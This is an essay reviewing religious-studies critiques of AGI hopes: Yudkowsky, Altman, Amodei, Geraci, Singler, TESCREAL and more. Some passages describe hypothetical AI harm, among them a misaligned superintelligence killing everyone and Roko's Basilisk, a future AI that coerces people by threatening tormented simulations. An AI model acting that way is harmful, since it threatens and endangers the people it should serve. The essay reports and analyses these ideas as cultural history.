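# Techno-messianism: the religious-studies critique of hopes for AGI

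## What it means to call AGI a redeemer

Techno-messianism means treating a technology, or the people who make it, as a redeemer. Some scholars of religion and some critics of the AI industry see it in statements like the opening of *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman went on to write that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that abundant intelligence and energy, together with good governance, could in theory give people anything else. The critics say that such hopes repeat an old pattern of belief in a coming redeemer who will set the world right, and that this pattern casts the people who build AI as prophets or saviours.

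### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The singularity is a predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In the usual account, this would happen through a feedback loop in which a machine good enough at AI research designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, expected ordinary signs beforehand. One sign he gives in *Technological Singularity* (1993) is automation that replaces higher- and higher-level jobs.

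Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology. Its best-known early group was the Extropians of California. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described them as wanting to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. Many transhumanists hope for mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer. Uploading matters to the religious comparison because it is supposed to let a person live on after the body dies.

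Eschatology, the widest of the religious terms, means teaching about the final fate of humanity and the world. The Nicene Creed, which many churches still recite, contains a short eschatology in its lines on the judgment of the living and the dead. Apocalypticism is the belief that the present flawed order will soon end and a perfected one will replace it. In the Book of Daniel, which took its final form in the 160s BCE while King Antiochus IV was suppressing Jewish worship, four beasts that stand for empires give way to an everlasting kingdom of the faithful. Millenarianism is the belief that an age of collective well-being on earth is near. In 1420 radical followers of the Czech reformer Jan Hus founded the town of Tábor, pooled their goods and waited for Christ's kingdom.

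Messianism is the expectation that a particular redeemer will come and set the world right. In 1665 and 1666, Jews across Europe and the Ottoman Empire believed that Sabbatai Zevi, a rabbi from Smyrna, was the messiah, and some sold their property to prepare for the return to the Holy Land. The movement collapsed when he converted to Islam after the Ottoman authorities made him choose between conversion and death.

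A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Altman expects an age of plenty soon, which is millenarian on a plain reading. But he also writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that the singularity "happens bit by bit", which has little in common with the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Hope for a happy future is messianic only if it includes a redeemer, and there is more than one candidate in writing about AI.

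### Machine, builder and prophet

Critics often conflate three claims. The first is that the machine is the redeemer, so people only have to build a superintelligence and it will save them. The second is that the builder is the redeemer, because somebody has to create the machine and make it good. The third and weakest is that the builder is a prophet who, like John the Baptist in the Gospels, announces what is coming and prepares people for it but does not save them.

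Calling the machine a redeemer, calling its builder a redeemer and calling someone a prophet each require different evidence. The evidence for the first is a promise about what the machine will do for humanity by its own power. For the second, it is a claim that one person or company has a unique part to play. For the third, a prediction joined to a call to prepare is enough, so the label is easily applied to many people who are not religious. Value the Markets' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* reprints a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that mixes the first two. He said that people in the industry talk "almost as if" they were "creating God or something", which describes the machine as a god and implies that its builders are vain. Zuckerberg was promoting his own company's AI at the time.

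### Yudkowsky's allegiance and his reversal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, gave the clearest statement of the machine as redeemer. In 1998 he declared, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," a line the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou quotes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. Yudkowsky added that he was with Them if it came down to "Us or Them".

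Yudkowsky explained his reasoning in other messages to fellow futurists that year. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), posted on 7 September when he was eighteen, he recalls reading a sentence by Vinge about the singularity and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. He then accepts that the only reward for his service may be a painful death for himself and the whole human race. In December, Yudkowsky (1998) gave the argument behind this. He did not trust human desires as a guide to what is worth doing, because evolution had shaped them. He wanted the true answers to that question, if it had any, and looked to a greater intelligence to find them. It mattered to him that this intelligence should exist, and "after that," he wrote, "I've handed over the responsibility."

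The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture the innocent for a little fun. He argued that if a year's delay would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving the singularity, the right thing would be to wait. Yudkowsky answered on 4 December 1998 that if human survival really is a moral good, the superintelligences will be bound by the same reasoning, so people can leave the obligation to them. On the same day, Yudkowsky told another correspondent that he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew this would mean humanity's death, though he had never proposed to exterminate anyone himself.

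Yudkowsky also argued on practical grounds that humanity would probably destroy itself with advanced weapons unless something more intelligent arrived first. Without it, "real soon, we're dead meat", he wrote in a message that den Otter (1999), another member of the list, quoted in a reply, and he put humanity's chances at 30% or less. The machine was therefore to be both a judge and, with luck, a rescuer. It is still an odd messiah, because Sabbatai Zevi's followers expected him to take them home, whereas Yudkowsky offered his allegiance to a machine that came with no promise to people and might take them apart for their atoms.

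The September message also contains one of the clearest examples of the builder as redeemer. Yudkowsky looks forward to the day when "the greatest hacker of them all" compiles the last line of code and looks out on "the Final Dawn". The hacker's closing words adapt a god's line from the Bhagavad Gita, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recalled when describing the first atomic test. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote this passage, the last paragraph of his manifesto, and he ruled the idea out within two years. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he wrote that the movement had no place for anyone who would count another person's success in building AI as a failure.

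That document shows how hard the evidence is to interpret, since critics and defenders can both quote it without misrepresenting Yudkowsky. He defines the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical" event, asks anyone who equates it with Armageddon to keep the two terms separate, and says that his principles are not articles of faith. But he titles one of them "Apotheosis", which means elevation to divine rank, and under it holds out the possibility of endless life and growth for every human being.

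In his April 2001 revision of the text, the same principle contains the beginning of his reversal. He writes that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be ethical in a way that people would recognise as kindness and love, but he now marks that as "unknown". He later came to believe that a superintelligence without human values would by default kill everyone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for a worldwide ban on frontier AI research.

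Yudkowsky's critics accordingly came to describe him as a prophet rather than a disciple. The philosopher Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL critique of Silicon Valley's ideologies, writes in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky has been "prophesying" for decades, and lists predictions that failed, including a singularity in 2021. Torres also argues that Yudkowsky still holds his old hope, and there is good evidence for this. A 2024 report from his institute says it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and argues only for waiting until humanity knows how to build them safely.

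Religious believers have often postponed the day they expected a redeemer to arrive. As early as 2007, a critic writing in Amor Mundi's *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* mocked the Singularitarians for sliding from an overconfident "soon" into "messianic cadences" about what will surely come in the end. Yudkowsky's postponement is different because he fears the redeemer will come too early, while a disappointed prophet has to explain why it is late. When asked about religion in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he was not religious.

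### Altman and Amodei

Altman's post is milder than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 1998, and it fits the first claim less well than its opening suggests. He writes that the industry is building "a brain for the world", that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next, and that the path ahead is mostly "lit". His last sentence, which begins "May we scale smoothly", has the form of a blessing. Yet the superintelligence he describes is something people use, and their own good ideas set the limit on what they get from it. He says that whole classes of jobs will go, and that somebody must first solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act on what people really want. After that, he wants access to be cheap and not concentrated in any one company. He credits "the whole industry, not just OpenAI", which weakens the case for seeing the builder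 as a redeemer. He does announce a new age and say how to prepare for it, which a reader could take as the role of a prophet. But he also sells the product, and that reader would have to show why salesmanship does not explain the post equally well.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, promises as much and rejects the religious reading in advance. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, a phrase he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. This is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as defined above. If all goes well, he expects radical gains in medicine, mental health, the economies of poor countries and democratic government.

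Amodei first explains why he had said so little about the benefits of AI. One reason is that too many public figures in AI, including company leaders, talk as if it were their personal mission to bring about the new world, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous "to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". The prophet in his simile resembles Moses more than John the Baptist, because he leads people as well as announcing what is to come. Amodei is therefore warning against both the second claim and the third.

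Much of the essay is consistent with the warning. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow change. These limits leave little room for an apocalyptic reading. The blog post *machina deus* on Continuations nevertheless treats the essay as a case of humanity's lasting desire to be ruled by a god, and finds "a deep longing" beneath its numbers and footnotes.

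Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel to the first. This time he directed it at pessimists. He rejects "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, any "quasi-religious" thinking about the risks. In a footnote, he adds that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons. Yet his own prose sometimes sounds religious, as when he writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage", that survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul", and that people have a way of finding the strength to prevail at what seems the last minute.

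Those lines are not enough to show that Amodei contradicts his footnote. In his account, the outcome depends on export controls, transparency laws and better ways of training models, and people have to do this work themselves, with no redeemer to do it for them. The tone does support the weakest of the three claims, since he foretells a trial and urges people to prepare for it.

### Way of the Future

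Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, went further than these statements and called for people to worship a machine. In 2015 he founded Way of the Future in California as a non-profit religious corporation, which the press discovered in 2017. It had tax-exempt status, and he was its unpaid head. Its declared purpose was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The church taught that a superintelligent AI could count as a deity because it would be so much more intelligent than humans, and that people who acknowledged this would find it easier to live alongside the machines.

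Levandowski argued that an AI that did everything a god can do would in effect be a god, even if it was not a god of thunder and lightning. Beth Singler, a scholar of religion at the University of Zurich, recalls this argument in Farsight's *Deus in Machina* and likens it to a Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by its performance alone. She says religious believers would find the idea ridiculous.

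He closed the church in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests the church was not very active. He reopened it in 2023 and said that, by his own count, a couple of thousand people wanted a "spiritual connection" with AI through it. Some commentators have wondered whether the church was a parody or a way to save tax.

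Declared religions of progress are older than computers. Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, recalls that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed one two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Such religions are rare, and Levandowski's is poor evidence about anyone else in the industry. It is also a weak example of messianism, because his church said more about what people should offer a new god, namely worship and peaceful coexistence, than about rescue.

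Critics allege that Altman and Yudkowsky are implicitly religious, meaning that they think in religious forms even though they profess no religion or deny having one. Levandowski, by contrast, stated in papers he filed that he was founding a religious organization. For Altman and Yudkowsky, the only evidence is the similarity between their texts and religious ones, so critics who rely on it must explain which similarities count and how to tell an inherited pattern from a coincidence.

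## How scholars of religion read hopes for AGI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Knox College in Illinois, has spent two decades working out which similarities between religion and hopes for AI matter. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he recalls needing a science for his doctoral thesis on religion, science and art, and picking robotics because he thought robots were cool. He then found that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

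### From the mortal body to the Mind Fire

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, named three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people into purified bodies that can live there. All three rest on a dualism that divides reality into good and bad parts. Geraci found the same elements in popular science books on robotics and AI, and he called the belief these books promote Apocalyptic AI.

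The parallel between religious hopes and hopes for AGI goes beyond what any two hopeful stories about the future share, because each element creates a need for the next. People who think of the mind as trapped in a bad body will feel alienated from that body and want a world where minds do better. They will need a new form to live in that world.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) takes the modern sources for the comparison mainly from two authors. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The ancient sources Geraci names are 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

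Dualism is the loosest match. Kurzweil separates the mind from the body when he writes that people "don't always need real bodies", because a virtual body will do in a virtual environment. In 4 Ezra, a Jewish text from about 100 CE, an angel says that God made not one world but two, meaning a corrupt age and a better one to come. Paul's contrast between flesh and spirit is closer to Kurzweil's dualism.

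Alienation is easier to find in both 4 Ezra and the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death, and he and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. 4 Ezra, written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, laments that the present age is full of sadness and infirmity. Moravec blames biology, whereas 4 Ezra blames sin and asks why God lets Israel's enemies prosper.

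In Revelation, God makes a new heaven and a new earth, where there is no more death or pain. Moravec's new world comes from robots, which he expects to spread across the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". He calls this the Mind Fire. Kurzweil expects the universe's "dumb" matter to turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

The closest match is the remaking of people. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern in the brain, so an uploaded copy would be as good as the original, and they think future machines could bring back the dead by simulating them. Paul tells the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the dead will rise in bodies that do not decay. In 2 Baruch, the righteous become like angels. The ancient and modern writers agree that people cannot enter the coming world as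 they are, and both offer the dead a place in it. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick dissents, expecting people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Both also divide the future into two stages. Moravec expects robots to provide a life of "comfortable tribalism" first, which he likens to the Garden of Eden, and minds to leave biology behind only later. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) quotes Geraci's name for the future the two authors offer, a "fantastic paradise". In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world passes away. The sequence in 4 Ezra is even closer to Moravec's. The messiah reigns for four hundred years, then he and everyone else die, and the world is silent for seven days before the resurrection.

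Ancient apocalyptic writers believed God had fixed the timetable, while Kurzweil relies on his Law of Accelerating Returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially. This makes evolution the redeemer rather than any person or company, so Geraci's comparison supports "apocalyptic" better than "messianic". Moravec did once sound as if the builder were the redeemer. When Geraci asked to meet him in Pittsburgh, he replied, as Geraci remembers it, that he was "too busy making it happen".

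Geraci thinks Kurzweil and Moravec used religious language on purpose, though both had rejected traditional religion. The evidence is good for Kurzweil, who describes his work as a "spiritual quest", writes of the need for a new religion and has spoken to Unitarian Universalist congregations. Moravec declined to talk, so Geraci has to infer his intent from the biblical allusions in his books.

### Prestige, money and religious work

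Geraci argues that themes of salvation give these books cultural authority, which has brought their authors publicity, money and a hearing in government. He notes that Congress invited Kurzweil to speak for a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and that the final text included concerns about human cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines. He also cites William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation who co-edited the reports of government-sponsored conferences on enhancing human performance while helping to found a group devoted to mind uploading. Another of his examples is Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded on a NASA campus with money from Google, and which had more than 1,200 applicants for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

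This evidence shows that the ideas were present more clearly than it shows that they changed anything. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research, but he does not show what it would have spent without them, and chipmakers and chemists had more ordinary reasons to want the money. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, but they may not have believed it. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where he spent a summer, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Geraci also counts a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as a sign of the idea's standing, although most contributors thought a machine equal to the brain was centuries away, a forecast that now looks wrong.

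Geraci found more enthusiasm in Second Life, an online world whose users build the landscape and move through it in virtual bodies. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he says he joined in 2007 and stayed for several years. He met Christians building churches and transhumanists building cyberpunk utopias, and concluded that Second Life helps people "see the potential for digital transcendence". The publisher's description of his 2010 book calls Apocalyptic AI "the ideology of choice for online gamers". Fieldwork among people who chose to live part of their lives in a virtual world cannot support a claim that broad.

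Geraci asks what these beliefs do for the people who hold them. He leaves open whether the predictions will come true and does not treat the beliefs as a mistake to correct. He borrows the historian of religions David Chidester's definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human, by comparison with what is above and below them. He also takes Chidester's term "authentic fake", for a fraudulent set of practices that still serves a real religious purpose by giving people meaning, community and a sense of transcendence. Scholars have applied the same idea to professional sport and to Coca-Cola's branding. Because so many things count as religious under this definition, Geraci's case depends much more on how well the predictions match apocalyptic texts. He admits to AI and Faith that he may see religion everywhere.

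### Japan and India

Geraci looked at Japan to test whether the dream of uploading comes from a Jewish and Christian inheritance or would arise in any culture that built robots, because of the robots themselves or human nature. He found religious ideas in Japanese robotics but no expectation of an apocalypse. Shinto recognises *kami*, or sacred power, in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rites when factories installed their first industrial robots. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that its maker had modelled on Buddhist sculpture. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci warns against reading too much into this remark, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori doubts that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

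As Geraci's theory predicts, none of these people expected robots to rescue them from their bodies. But he relied mostly on other people's books about Japan and said that the subject needed considerably more data. He has since acknowledged research showing that Japanese government and industry worked hard to promote the image of a nation at ease with robots, so ancient religion explains less of the contrast than he first suggested.

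In 2010 Geraci wrote that nobody knew how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there. A research grant later took him to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore to find out. The scientists and engineers he interviewed usually began by saying that religion and science had little to do with each other in India, and then described religious rituals in their own laboratories. One was Ayudha Puja, a Hindu festival at which people honour their tools. Here too, religion and technology mix without any promise of escape from the body. But Geraci also reports that Apocalyptic AI has spread from the United States to other countries. People can evidently adopt the belief without a Christian upbringing, so a Christian heritage may explain how it began without explaining why all its current adherents hold it.

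### Hope, despair and the basilisk

Beth Singler looked for the same pattern among living people in a study published in 2019, comparing a group that hoped for a technological transformation with a group in which some people dreaded one. The hopeful group was a philosophical society, founded by undergraduates, that held a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university in March 2016. Its Facebook group had 681 members, but she counted about 60 active participants, roughly four men to every woman. She took part in the discussions and kept the society anonymous.

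One speaker told the audience they had a duty to phase out suffering, and that technology could adjust people to be happier from birth. Others discussed a posthuman future among the stars. Singler calls this existential hope, the belief that technology can remake the human mind and body for the better. She also thought the society's search for one ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God. When she said so in a session for newcomers, they strongly denied it.

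The second group was LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded to refine "the art of human rationality". Singler read it without taking part. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84.2% of respondents to a question about religion held no religious views. Only 29.9% came from families without a religious affiliation, so most had presumably grown up around religion and left it. This fits Geraci's idea of an inherited pattern, though many other groups of young atheists would have similar backgrounds.

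Her example of existential despair is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010. He imagined a future superintelligence that wants to end suffering, and so wants people to build it as early as possible. It cannot change the past, but people can foresee what it will do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and failed to help, they will help, which gives it a reason to carry out the punishment. It could punish even the dead, by creating simulated copies of them and tormenting the copies for ever. Only people who have heard of the idea are at risk, so it is named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that killed anyone who looked at it.

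Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers, and the ban made the basilisk famous.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler reads the basilisk as a version of Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that living as a believer is prudent, because a believer stands to gain infinite happiness if God exists and loses little if not. In both arguments, even a tiny probability of an infinite reward or punishment outweighs any finite loss. They also share a weakness, since a different god might punish believers, and a different AI might punish the people who helped to build the first one. But unlike Pascal's God, whose existence doesn't depend on what people do, the basilisk is no threat if everybody refuses to build it.

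Some forum members noticed the resemblance to religion themselves, and some said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school. Singler told Last Word on Nothing that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" adopting religious categories. But the post was by one user, the forum's founder tried to suppress it, and Singler did not measure how many readers believed it.

She traces both hope and despair to anxiety. The conference speakers wanted a new kind of human because the suffering of present humans distressed them, and the forum's frightened readers imagined a mind where they did not expect one. She adds that both moods, like prophecy, lead to calls for action. This is plausible, but anxiety about the future also has non-religious results, such as buying insurance. It therefore explains why someone might want a rescuer better than why the rescue should take a religious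 form.

### Blessed by the algorithm

For her next study, *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) moved from small groups to the general public. She collected 181 tweets containing the title phrase, dated from September 2014 to October 2019, and sorted them by hand. The largest group, 54 tweets, gave no context beyond the feeling of being blessed. Another 33 concerned luck in gig work, 31 the success or failure of something the user had posted, and 19 good recommendations from services such as Spotify. She put 15 under specifically religious content, 7 under complaints and 3 under science fiction, and the remaining 19 fitted two categories. The number of tweets peaked in March 2018, after a Twitter executive repeated a remark he had overheard from a Lyft driver, who said he had been "blessed by the algorithm" that day.

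Singler concludes that people fall back on ideas about gods to describe a system that affects their income but that they cannot inspect. Some wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural, and others suggested that users could win favour through prayer or virtue. She found only seven tweets about being cursed. *Comment by Evolvi to Singler* (2023) takes the study as support for the view that modern technology has not disenchanted the world.

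Only 26 of the 181 tweets had religious content beyond the phrase itself, even counting the mixed ones, and several of those were jokes. Singler says that the phrase is uncommon and that she is not claiming a trend. She defends the study by arguing that jokes and metaphors can shape belief, but proving that they did so here would take a much larger offline study. The tweets are also about software that ranks videos and assigns taxi rides, so they are weak evidence about hopes for AGI.

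Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, again call the tweets "relatively small in number". They suggest that religious metaphors flourish because people cannot settle what kind of thing AI is. They also compare the quarrel between people who worry about AI's present harms and those who fear extinction with divisions within some faiths between believers who work in the here and now and those who wait for the end. The comparison is suggestive, but in describing the quarrel they mistake the one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman and others signed in May 2023 for a call to pause AI development, which came from a different letter.

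In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, Singler discusses people who think a godlike AI is already here. She describes a small community devoted to Leilan, a goddess its members believe they have found in the output of language models, and says that people send her examples of "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" every week. Unlike the conference-goers, these believers accept the religious description. They fit messianism poorly, though, because they are not waiting for anyone. Singler says that policy makers, too, now talk of AI as a form of "salvation".

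### Race and empire

Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies race and computing at the Open University in Britain, objects that Geraci's history leaves out race and colonialism. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks whom he means by "our". Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. He argues that a promise to free people from their bodies looks different given that Europeans long ranked people by their skin. He also faults Geraci for passing over Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk whose scheme of three ages shaped later Christian ideas about the end of history. Joachim identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with an Antichrist, and Columbus later drew on his prophecies.

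Ali also argues that Apocalyptic AI is partly a response to "White Crisis", white people's anxiety about challenges to their dominance. He says colonial thought ranked Europeans as human and everyone else as less than human. Now that this ranking is under attack, he argues, transhumanism would restore the distance by making white Westerners more than human.

The first part of the critique is well supported. Ali documents the omission, and Singler's observations support some of his claims about who holds these beliefs. Most people at her conference were young white men, and 2,059 of the 3,181 respondents to the LessWrong survey were white and non-Hispanic. But he offers very little evidence that racial anxiety motivates them. He quotes nothing from Moravec or Kurzweil to show that it moved them, and the make-up of a group does not reveal why its members believe what they do. The dates do not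 support his claim either. He places White Crisis in the early twentieth century, the 1960s and the years around 2016, while Moravec and Kurzweil published their main books between 1988 and 2005. Ali says that racial anxiety contributes to transhumanism but is not its only cause. He also says that his reading holds whether transhumanists are liberal or libertarian, which makes it hard to think of evidence that would count against it.

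Geraci accepted Ali's criticism of his work. He and a co-author introduced Ali's essay, praising it for exposing the limits of Geraci's analysis and for showing how much the study of religion and science needs critical race theory. He has since written about how European colonisers used the study of religion to rule. In southern Africa, they said the Khoikhoi people had a religion in times of peace and denied it when they wanted Khoikhoi land. Geraci uses this history to warn about how people might one day treat intelligent robots. In both texts, he leaves out Ali's claim that white anxiety helps to drive the hope for AGI.

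## The TESCREAL critique and its critics

Ali offered little evidence that ideas about race drive the hope for AGI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a related charge and support it with many more documents. Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, founded DAIR, a research institute meant to counter the influence of large technology companies. Torres is the philosopher who accuses Yudkowsky of decades of failed prophecy. In April 2024 the two published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven ideologies that, they argue, drive the race to build AGI.

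### The argument from eugenics

Gebru and Torres write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that nobody can properly test a system with no defined use, unlike one with a specific job. They ask why so many AI researchers treat AGI as an unquestioned goal. They argue that the goal comes from values rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that seven ideologies carried these values forward. The dates below come from Globaia's digest of the paper.

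| Ideology | Began | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to overcome human limits |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, and free markets should steer the growth |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | The singularity is coming, and people should help to bring it about |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
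| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, especially about AI |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | late 2010s | Improving the far future is a key moral priority, or in the strong version the overriding one |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, lists what they think the seven TESCREAL ideologies have in common: historical roots and overlapping communities, an eschatology, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence, much of it through billionaires' money.

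The TESCREAL ideologies have their roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and encouraged people with favoured traits to have children while preventing others from doing so. The second wave came after advances in genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two authors, Gebru says she had expected a subtle link to eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

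Descent from eugenics proves little by itself. Galton also invented statistical regression, and an economist who uses it is not practising eugenics. Gebru and Torres therefore have to show that the old attitudes persist, and they do have evidence. In 2002 Bostrom's list of existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future, included "dysgenic pressures", meaning less intelligent people having more children than intelligent ones. In 1996 he had sent the Extropian mailing list a racist message about intelligence. He apologised for it in 2023, but Torres objects that he did not retract its claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that, according to a former effective altruist, deducted points for an IQ of 100. This evidence is damaging to the people and the organisation concerned, but it does not show how common such views are among the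 many thousands of others whom the acronym covers.

The overlap between the communities is easier to establish. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, worked closely with Goertzel and helped found longtermism. His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres proposed the acronym because listing such affiliations every time a name came up was unmanageable.

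Gebru and Torres then connect these people to the AI companies. Goertzel co-wrote the first book on AGI and aimed for a "transhuman AGI" that would succeed humanity. Jaan Tallinn, a funder of rationalist and longtermist groups, was an early investor in DeepMind. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Many of the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had ties to effective altruism, as did some of the company's first backers. Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to them.

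Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build a machine for everything and instead make "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Their strongest argument for this is that a general system can't be adequately tested, which doesn't depend on the history of eugenics or on religion. Companies do test such systems with large sets of sample tasks and deliberate attempts at misuse, but no sample can cover an unlimited range of uses. A personal computer has no fixed purpose either, but engineers can check its processor against a specification, and nobody has written one for general intelligence.

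### A secular religion

Eschatology is only one of the four things the paper says the ideologies share, and the rest of its case doesn't depend on it. Under eschatology, Gebru and Torres include both the promise of "paradise-engineering" and the warning that a badly aligned AGI would by default mean doom. They note that some of the people who give the warning still think the potential benefits are worth the risk. They also describe a quest for something like a "machine-god".

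Writing alone, Torres makes a much larger claim. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig, argues that a group of twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion gives and invented a secular religion to replace it. In Torres's account, its followers expect to live forever in a heaven they make themselves. They also plan to build a god, which will be a demon instead if AGI turns on them. Torres told Religion News Service that the faith also has a resurrection, and that the singularity resembles the Rapture and the AI apocalypse resembles the final judgment. Geraci found some of the same elements but left open whether the predictions would come true, while Torres calls the promised utopia a "mirage" that would end in human extinction.

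Some of these parallels are close. Huxley argued for a religion without a god in *Religion Without Revelation* (1927), so Torres is right about at least one founder. Goertzel's manifesto promises to achieve "by scientific means, most of the promises of religions". Bostrom has signed up with Alcor, a company that freezes its customers after death in the hope that someone can later revive them.

The analogy with divine judgment fits badly. In Christian teaching God separates the righteous from the wicked, but the AI that Yudkowsky fears would kill everyone, including the people who warned against it. In the Rapture, as many evangelicals understand it, Christ takes believers to heaven and leaves everyone else behind, but the singularity involves no such selection. Only Roko's Basilisk would sort people by what they have done, and few people are known to have believed in it.

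Torres speaks partly from experience. They left the evangelical Christianity of their childhood, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now call themself an "ardent apostate". But in an interview with Mindplex, Torres gave another reason for becoming a transhumanist. They had started as a critic, then decided that the technologies were coming anyway and that it made more sense to join the transhumanists and steer the project than to resist it. Both accounts may be true, but the second is an ordinary strategic argument that could have persuaded someone who had no lost faith to replace.

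In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning, and points out that they have looked for it in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If a community that works for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This answers the part of Torres's claim about purpose and hope, but not the part about immortality, which the manifesto's signers did not promise.

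### Sects of one faith

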